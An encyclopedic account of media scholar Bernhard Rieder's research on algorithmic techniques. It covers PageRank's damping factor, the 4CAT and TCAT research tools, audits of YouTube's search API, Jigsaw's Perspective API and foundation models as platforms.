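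Rieder wrote the book partly out of unease with his own field. Media scholars tended to treat code as the essence of software, but experienced developers spend much of their time combining parts that others have written. A developer can install a free machine learning library and train a first classifier in little more than an hour, and may understand the method only roughly. In *The historical trajectories of algorithmic techniques*, an interview published that February, Stevenson, Helmond and Rieder (2020) discuss how software-making is "constantly faced with the ‘legacies’ of previous work".

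He calls these reusable methods algorithmic techniques. A technique is definite enough to write down and teach, but loose enough for developers to adapt it to many purposes. Researchers can therefore study techniques even when companies keep their own systems secret. Facebook won't disclose how it filters its News Feed, but textbooks and journals explain the principles of machine learning and the reasons their inventors gave for them.

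Mechanology, the other main term, comes from the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon. He wanted a discipline that would study the inner workings of machines and their relations with each other, somewhat as psychology and sociology study people, without reducing machines to their uses or effects. For Rieder this means asking how a technique works, where it came from, and what else a developer could have done with it.

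Four chapters do this for different groups of techniques:

- Chapter 4 begins with library classification and moves to coordinate indexing, in which each document has a set of independent terms that searchers can combine as they like. This took power from the librarian who had designed the catalogue. Relational databases later developed the principle further.
- Chapter 5 covers early attempts to process whole texts, by Hans Peter Luhn, Gerard Salton, Karen Spärck Jones and others, and the rise of the feature vector, the row of numbers that procspace used to compare documents.
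- Chapter 6 uses the Bayes classifier, a simple statistical method from the early 1960s, to explain machine learning. Rieder calls such learning an "interested reading of reality", because someone chooses the purpose for which the program looks for patterns.
- Chapter 7 follows the analysis of networks from sociometry, which measured who liked whom in small groups, through the counting of scientific citations to Google.

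### PageRank on eight pages

Chapter 7 shows how much can depend on a single number. PageRank gives a page $A$ the score

$$r(A) = \frac{1-\alpha}{N} + \alpha\left(\frac{r(B_1)}{|B_1|} + \dots + \frac{r(B_n)}{|B_n|}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of pages on the web, $B_1$ to $B_n$ are the pages that link to $A$, and $|B|$ is the number of links on page $B$. Each page divides its score among the pages it links to. The damping factor $\alpha$ sets how much of that score gets through. (The book prints $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$ the other way round, which doesn't fit its own discussion.)

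Take a web of eight pages. Pages a, b and c each link to H, and H links only to X. Pages d and e link to Y. Nobody links to the pages with small letters, so each of them scores $(1-\alpha)/8$. If that amount counts as 1, the others score as follows:

| Page | Incoming links | Score | α = 0.85 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 3 | $1+3\alpha$ | 3.55 | **2.50** | **1.60** |
| X | 1 | $1+\alpha+3\alpha^2$ | **4.02** | 2.25 | 1.32 |
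| Y | 2 | $1+2\alpha$ | 2.70 | 2.00 | 1.40 |

X has only one incoming link, but it comes from H, which has three. When $\alpha$ is 0.85, the value Google usually gave, X ranks first. H overtakes X once $\alpha$ falls below two thirds, and Y does too below one third, so the pages then rank by their number of incoming links. Rieder ran a similar test on a larger random network, where a page with six incoming links rose from seventh place to first as he lowered $\alpha$ from 0.85 to 0.4.

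He reads this as a choice between two ideas of power. With a low $\alpha$, the web works roughly like an election in which every page has one vote, while a high $\alpha$ gives more weight to links from powerful pages. He calls Google's setting largely "conservative", in the literal sense that it protects the existing order, though he adds that the masses it held back were mostly spammers. He had earlier described PageRank as a measure of popularity, but now thought this missed how much the standing of the linking page counts.

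Google's founders used damping because, without it, pages that link only to each other can accumulate score endlessly. They also compared $\alpha$ to the habits of a bored surfer who follows a few links and then jumps somewhere else. Rieder objects that neither reason explains why the result should measure importance. Google used a single value for the whole web, whereas the statistician Leo Katz, who had used a similar factor in 1953, thought its value should depend on the group. He wrote that news that the new school principal is handsome and unmarried would travel fast in a ladies' garden club and hardly at all among businessmen at lunch.

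Jon Kleinberg's HITS, an alternative from about the same time, first finds the pages that match a query and then calculates authority only among those, so a site that dominates one subject has no automatic advantage in another. But HITS needs a new calculation for each search, whereas Google could compute PageRank in advance, about once a month. Computing time also affects the choice of $\alpha$, since a higher value takes more rounds of calculation.

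Rieder accepts that analysing PageRank alone is not enough to show how Google ranks pages now, as Google almost certainly combines it with text matching, user feedback and much else. Google could even use users' clicks to set $\alpha$, in which case no engineer would need to hold a view about power. He argues that studying techniques still teaches the vocabulary of such systems, though he admits that how companies combine the techniques is increasingly hard to decipher.

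The same vocabulary can also serve other purposes. Rieder describes his small program TermCloud Search, which made a cloud of the keywords from 500 Yahoo results. A search for "bp" showed "oil spill" among the terms, and clicking on it showed the results with that tag. He wanted users to see that a subject had several sides before they settled on an answer. The program depended on Yahoo's search API, which no longer exists.

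## Tool maintenance, research on AI and present position, 2020 to 2026

In May 2020, a month before *Engines of Order* came out, the Dutch foundation PDI-SSH, which funds digital infrastructure for the social sciences and humanities, agreed to pay for the upkeep of the Amsterdam group's research software. The amount is undocumented. The project, Capture and Analysis Tools for Social Media Research (CAT4SMR), was funded from September 2020 to August 2025, according to its own summary.

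The University of Amsterdam's *Platform Digitale Infrastructuur* page lists the grant under Rieder's name, but he shared the work with Erik Borra and Stijn Peeters. No source describes how they divided it. They wanted the money for programming, negotiations with platform owners, teaching material and tests of whether the tools' results were reliable. They also hoped to revive Netvizz, but there is no sign that they did.

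The closing workshop, on 3 September 2024, dealt with the use of large AI models in internet research. CAT4SMR's *Call for Participation* suggested topics including "the delegation of interpretative agency" to such models, which is close to the theme of Rieder's thesis.

### 4CAT and the upkeep of tools

The DMI and OILab, another Amsterdam research group, developed the newest of the main tools, 4CAT (the Capture and Analysis Toolkit). Unlike TCAT, which works only with Twitter, 4CAT has a separate module for each source, such as 4chan, Reddit, Telegram or TikTok, and a set of "processors" that filter or analyse the collected data. The DMI lets other programmers write both source modules and processors. If a platform closes its API, the group loses one module but can keep using the rest.

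4CAT also handles images, video and sound. CAT4SMR recommends using it with Zeeschuimer, a browser extension that scrapes social media. In Utrecht University's *Interview with Jeroen Bakker and Sander Prins* (2023), Prins, who brought 4CAT to Utrecht, calls it "a godsend" for researchers who don't program.

Reddit is an example of what the upkeep involves. Many researchers got their Reddit data from Pushshift, a free service that tried to copy every post, but its recent coverage seemed patchy and its collection code wasn't public, so CAT4SMR worked out how to collect the data without it. Reddit numbers its threads in order and writes the numbers in base 36, which uses the letters a to z as extra digits. The thread "ezz3td", for example, is number 906,950,929 and the next is "ezz3te", so a program can request threads one after another.

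One Reddit API key allowed 60 requests a minute for up to 100 items each, or 100 items a second. In mid-2021 people posted roughly 40 threads and 100 comments a second on Reddit, so one key could collect all the threads but not the comments as well. Four or five keys would be enough for both, but Reddit's terms forbid getting around the limit. CAT4SMR acknowledged this and said Pushshift most likely got around the limit the same way. A collection that depends on this method can stop working as soon as Reddit enforces its terms.

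### The end of DMI-TCAT

TCAT depended on the first version of Twitter's API, which the company began to replace. The Digital Methods Initiative's *The Future of TCAT* (2022) warned users that on 29 April 2022 Twitter had stopped approving new applications for the channels TCAT needed, which made it hard to set up a new copy. On 31 October Twitter would also retire the one percent sample that Gerlitz and Rieder had used. The DMI was developing 4CAT to work with the second version of the API, so TCAT users had an alternative.

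That option lasted about four months. On 2 February 2023 Twitter announced that free access to both versions of its API would end a week later, in a post that Hawksey (2023) reproduced. Elon Musk, who had bought the company the previous autumn, said the aim was to limit abuse by "scammers & opinion manipulators" and mentioned a price of $100 a month, according to Hendrix (2023) in *Twitter API Changes Set to Disrupt Public Interest Research*.

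TCAT was already in decline when Musk took over Twitter, and the paywall he introduced mainly affected its replacement. The DMI archived TCAT's code on 9 January 2025, so anyone can still read it, but development has stopped. The sources don't include the date when the last working copy stopped receiving tweets.

### Toolmaking as authorship

Rieder, Peeters and Borra drew on their experience as toolmakers in *From tool to tool-making* (2024). They found that researchers paid plenty of attention to tools but little to toolmakers, whose power they recognized only vaguely. The usual word for that power is "bias", which suggests that the tool has distorted a correct result. They argue that toolmakers have a deeper influence on how people do research. For example, once TCAT makes hashtag networks easy to produce, people start asking questions about clusters of hashtags.

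For this reason they treat toolmaking as a form of authorship, which they call "hybrid and relational", and look at how a toolmaker's motives and commitments affect what the software does. They also discuss developing tools with others, maintaining them, and "ethics by design", which means dealing with ethical problems in the software itself instead of leaving them all to the user. Privacy was already a concern in 2021, when Peeters, Borra and Rieder gave a talk to open-source developers, *Making Tools for Social Media Research*. They named data protection law and the platforms' control of APIs as their two main concerns.

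In that talk they had recommended open source code to make methods transparent. In the article they call open code and open data "somewhat overused" answers. Code shows what a program does, but often not why its makers included one feature and left out another, so they want toolmakers to explain their own way of working.

They conclude that the most pressing problems lie in the institutional arrangements for maintaining research software. This is convincing, though "authorship" is a slightly awkward word for it because it draws attention to individuals. Unlike an article, which stays readable after its authors move on, a tool like TCAT stops working when a platform changes its API and nobody adapts the code. CAT4SMR paid for such work for five years, but platforms will keep changing their APIs after that.

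### Eleven searches on YouTube

Rieder, Padilla and Coromina (2025), in *Forgetful by Design?*, tested the search function of YouTube's API, which hundreds of studies had used without much checking. A search returns at most 500 videos, but YouTube Data Tools can collect more by searching each day separately, up to 3,500 for a week. Starting in April 2024, Rieder and his colleagues ran eleven queries every week for six months, each time asking for videos published since 15 October 2023.

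They compared two of YouTube's settings for sorting results, "date" and "relevance", the default. Sorting should only change the order of the videos, but the two settings returned very different collections. To measure precision, the share of results that fit the query, they looked for the search terms in each video's title, description and tags. Four of the queries show the range ("mukbang" videos show people eating, usually a lot):

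| Query | Found by date | Precision | Found by relevance | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament election | 8,933 | 57.6% | 72,767 | 17.2% |
| Angela Merkel | 4,629 | 82.5% | 27,433 | 33.6% |
| Ukraine war | 123,028 | 84.0% | 159,649 | 73.4% |
| Mukbang | 226,394 | 95.3% | 254,098 | 82.3% |

Sorting by relevance returned much unrelated material, such as videos on the Indian general election, but it also returned more matching videos than sorting by date for every query except "mukbang". For the European election, it found 12,499 matching videos, compared with 5,145 by date. Rieder and his co-authors therefore recommend sorting by relevance and then filtering by keyword, except for the very largest topics.

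The worst problem was that searches found far fewer older videos. For "Ukraine war" and "mukbang", a search found about 450 videos for each of the latest 20 days, about 130 for each of the 40 days before those, and about 20 or fewer for any earlier day. At these rates, someone studying a 20-day period would get about 9,000 videos by searching straight away and at most about 400 two months later. Most, if not all, of the missing videos were still on YouTube. The decline was weaker for small topics, and date searches for Merkel and two other politicians showed little or none.

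The European election of June 2024 served as a test case. On the day after the vote, a search by relevance found 2,105 matching videos from the preceding month. Five weeks later it found 1,246, and after another five weeks only 500. Popular videos also dropped out of the results. Of the ten most viewed videos in the first search, nine still appeared after five weeks but only five after ten weeks.

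Repeating a search did not return the same videos. A search for "mukbang" videos from one week found 2,407. The same search, run a week later, returned only 775 of these, plus 1,510 others. Ten consecutive searches for "chatgpt" videos from a single day raised the total found from 456 to 773.

Rieder and colleagues conclude that the search function is not adequate for robust academic research. They tested only eleven queries, but the differences are so large that a few odd queries are unlikely to explain them. They could only guess at the cause, which they think is probably a preference for recent videos. The finding also affects work done with Rieder's own software. Earlier studies of videos on Islam and on vaccination had used the day-by-day feature to collect everything on their subject. His 2018 study of rankings is less affected, because it recorded what YouTube showed each day and didn't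 depend on collecting every video.

### A second test, and the right to data

Efstratiou (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Return That*, tested the same search function on older events, including the Brexit referendum and the 2014 World Cup. For each of six topics, he searched every hour of a 28-day period separately, and he repeated the whole collection 16 times between February and April 2025. Each collection took 4,032 searches. A search uses 100 units of a daily allowance that is normally 10,000, so a researcher without extra quota would need 40 days for one collection.

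He compared collections with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of videos in both by the number in either:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

After three months, the Jaccard similarity had fallen to about 0.3 for some topics, which means that two collections of equal size would share about 46% of their videos. The number of videos hardly changed, so the problem is easy to miss. The 500-video limit can't explain the drop, since no hourly search returned more than 31 videos.

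Efstratiou found that shorter videos with more likes came back more often, whereas Rieder and colleagues found no effect of popularity. Efstratiou's statistical model explained little of the variation, so the disagreement may not mean much. Their practical advice differs more. Efstratiou recommends splitting a topic into narrower ones, which gave steadier results, and thinks splitting a search by time is not worth the effort. Rieder and colleagues advise searching early and often, which is possible for an upcoming election but not for one held ten years ago.

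The audits matter for the Digital Services Act, which legally requires platforms to give researchers access that was previously voluntary. Article 40(12) covers data that is already public, while Article 40(4) also lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request other data. Rieder and colleagues say that YouTube's search falls short of Article 40(4), though Article 40(12) looks like the closer fit for public videos. The detailed rules for vetted access took effect on 29 October 2025. That December, the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for obstructing access to public data.

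Researchers in late 2026 therefore have a legal right to the kind of data Rieder and Hofmann wanted in 2020, at least for studying systemic risks in the EU. It is unclear how well access for vetted researchers works in practice, or whether YouTube has repaired its search. If it hasn't, the right is hard to use, because researchers can't request details of a video they don't know exists.

### Scoring comments with Perspective API

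In *The fabrics of machine moderation* (2021), Rieder and Yarden Skop, of the University of Siegen, studied Perspective API, an AI system from the Google unit Jigsaw that many news sites used to moderate comments. It gives each comment a "toxicity" score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely a reader is to find the comment toxic, not how bad it is. Rieder and Skop interviewed Jigsaw's former chief scientist and people from *The New York Times*, the Wikimedia Foundation and the Coral Project, which makes commenting software. They also read Jigsaw's documentation, code and academic papers.

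They describe how the system came about in five steps:

1. Jigsaw chose a problem. Its staff met women whom Gamergate supporters had harassed, and concluded that abuse drives people out of conversations and that human moderators can't keep up with it.
2. It collected examples. At least ten paid online workers rated each comment, without seeing the conversation around it. A separate set of models learned from 16 million comments that *The New York Times* had moderated.
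3. Its engineers trained neural networks on the examples. Jigsaw also ran public contests, one of which drew 4,500 teams and gave it a cheap source of ideas.
4. It revised the models after release. Critics had found that comments with words like "gay" got high scores, so Jigsaw drew up a list of 51 identity terms and added harmless Wikipedia articles containing them to the training data. The list left out terms for social class.
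5. Websites decided how to use the scores. *El País* warned people before they posted a comment, while Jigsaw's browser plugin Tune let readers set the level of toxicity they wanted to see.

Many people therefore influence whether a comment appears, as with the search engines Rieder had called "black foam" in 2005, but this time he says more about who has more power. *The New York Times* had some bargaining power because Google wanted its archive. A small newspaper has to accept the models as they are, along with other people's idea of a good discussion. "Toxicity" also does not distinguish trolling from justified anger, so a site that filters by it may silence people with good reason to be angry.

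Rieder and Skop still liked that outsiders could test the models, choose among them and send corrections, which large platforms rarely allow with their own moderation systems. They suggested that public institutions or civil society groups could offer similar services, and asked what would happen if Google stopped the project.

Google is shutting down Perspective API. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day and offers no direct help with moving to another service. Jigsaw says that AI has advanced and demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen. The closure will also affect academic research. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) counts 241 papers on or using the service, of which 140 used it to measure toxicity or filter text, including 61 that evaluated language models. Despite its openness, Jigsaw never fully disclosed the main models'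 training data, so no one can rebuild those models exactly.

### Foundation models as platforms

After analysing a single company's system with Skop, Rieder turned to more general AI systems with Sarah Burkhardt in *Foundation models are platform models* (2024). A foundation model is a very large model that a company trains on a broad range of data and that others can then apply to many tasks. ChatGPT and Midjourney run on such models. Burkhardt and Rieder examine prompting, the practice of directing a model with written instructions, as an algorithmic technique in the sense of *Engines of Order*.

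The argument starts from the claim that prompting makes a model programmable. Jigsaw needed a large collection of rated comments to detect insults, whereas a developer using a foundation model can write a sentence asking it to identify insults and test it the same afternoon. People with very different skills can therefore build on the same model, which makes it a platform in the computing sense.

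Burkhardt and Rieder then ask who benefits, and discuss close interaction with users, a new distribution of costs, and lock-in. For example, a business that no longer has to train its own classifier saves money at first but may pay for every use afterwards. If it has adapted hundreds of prompts to one model, it can't easily switch to another. They conclude that foundation models strengthen Big Tech's dominance over computing and, because the models have so many uses, over many other industries. Rieder also took part in van der Vlist, Helmond and colleagues' 2024 conference panel on the subject, *The Political Economy of AI as Platform*.

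Since then, the lock-in argument has weakened in one respect. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that anyone could download and run, and customers of such models can change suppliers without changing models. But they still need a lot of computing power, which many rent from large cloud companies. *Antitrust & AI supply chains* leaves open whether the market will end in "winner-take-most-or-all" or whether AI might instead bring new business models. The closure of Perspective fits Burkhardt and Rieder's account better, because customers who replace it with a general model will depend on a supplier for a much wider range of tasks.

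### Andrew Tate on YouTube

In August 2022, YouTube removed the official channels of Andrew Tate, an influencer known for his misogyny. In *The Tate-space on YouTube*, Rieder, August and Latil (2026) asked what happened to his material afterwards. They examined a small number of top-ranked videos from searches in 2022 and 2024, and a collection of more than 112,000 videos.

Tate remained highly visible because a loose network of other people repackaged his messages in interviews, remixes and formats typical of YouTube. Rieder and his co-authors call the result the "Tate-space", an "ambient ideological environment". "Ambient" means that the ideology is spread throughout the environment rather than coming from one speaker or manifesto. A viewer watching videos about motivation or becoming a successful man may also encounter far-right talking points.

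This makes moderation difficult, since YouTube can delete a channel more easily than it can remove an outlook spread across thousands of other people's videos. The study concludes that YouTube made substantial efforts but that recommendations spread the material faster than moderators could deal with it. The finding about recommendations is the hardest to check from outside. In 2023, YouTube removed "related videos" from its API, which one of Rieder's own network modules had used.

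### Present position

In September 2026 the University of Amsterdam still listed Rieder as an associate professor in its media studies department and a collaborator with the Digital Methods Initiative (DMI). His research still centres on software and ranking. The university's publication list for 2025 includes a study with Zavala Barreda of how makers of educational apps compete for visibility in Apple's App Store, and a comparison of Dutch television and social media on the "refugee crisis". He also wrote a chapter with Daniel Jurg and Salvatore Romano on YouTube's moderation for the DMI's *Content Moderation across Social Media Platforms* (2025).

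His profile still describes his software work as part of CAT4SMR, although the project's documented funding ended in August 2025 and no new grant appears in the sources. The profile lists no ancillary activities (work outside his university job), so his role in the European Commission's platform observatory has probably ended, though the end date is undocumented.
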